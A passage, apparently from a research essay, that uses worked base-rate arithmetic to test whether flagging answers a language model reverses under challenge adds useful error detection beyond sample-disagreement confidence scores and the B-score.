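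Now suppose some of the challenges contradict facts the model knows well, and the model sticks to those facts. The flag still fires on 40% of the wrong answers, but now also on 30% of the right ones, or 255 answers. The share of flagged answers that are wrong falls to 60/315, or 19%. The user must check more than twice as many answers to find the same 60 errors, and a flagged answer is only slightly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. A rate of 30% is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted contradiction about that often on popular subjects when its own answer was in the conversation.

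Even the better flag may add nothing if the user already has a confidence score. Suppose that disagreement among samples has already flagged 90 of the 150 wrong answers and 170 of the 850 right ones. That leaves 740 answers, of which 60, or 8%, are wrong. If the reversion flag fires on 40% of these wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, 24 of the 92 newly flagged answers are wrong, or 26%, and the flag is worth adding. But if most of the errors it can detect are among the 90 already flagged, it might fire on only 10% of the remaining wrong answers. Then 6 of the 74 newly flagged answers are wrong, or 8%, the same rate as among all 740.

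A fair trial would therefore measure reversion on answers that the more easily computed signals did not flag. The B-score is a discouraging precedent, since on standard test sets it added almost nothing to a simple count of repeated answers. However, the B-score relies on repeating the same question, so it cannot detect a default answer that the model gives every time. A test that changes the detail that determines the answer might detect more of those errors.
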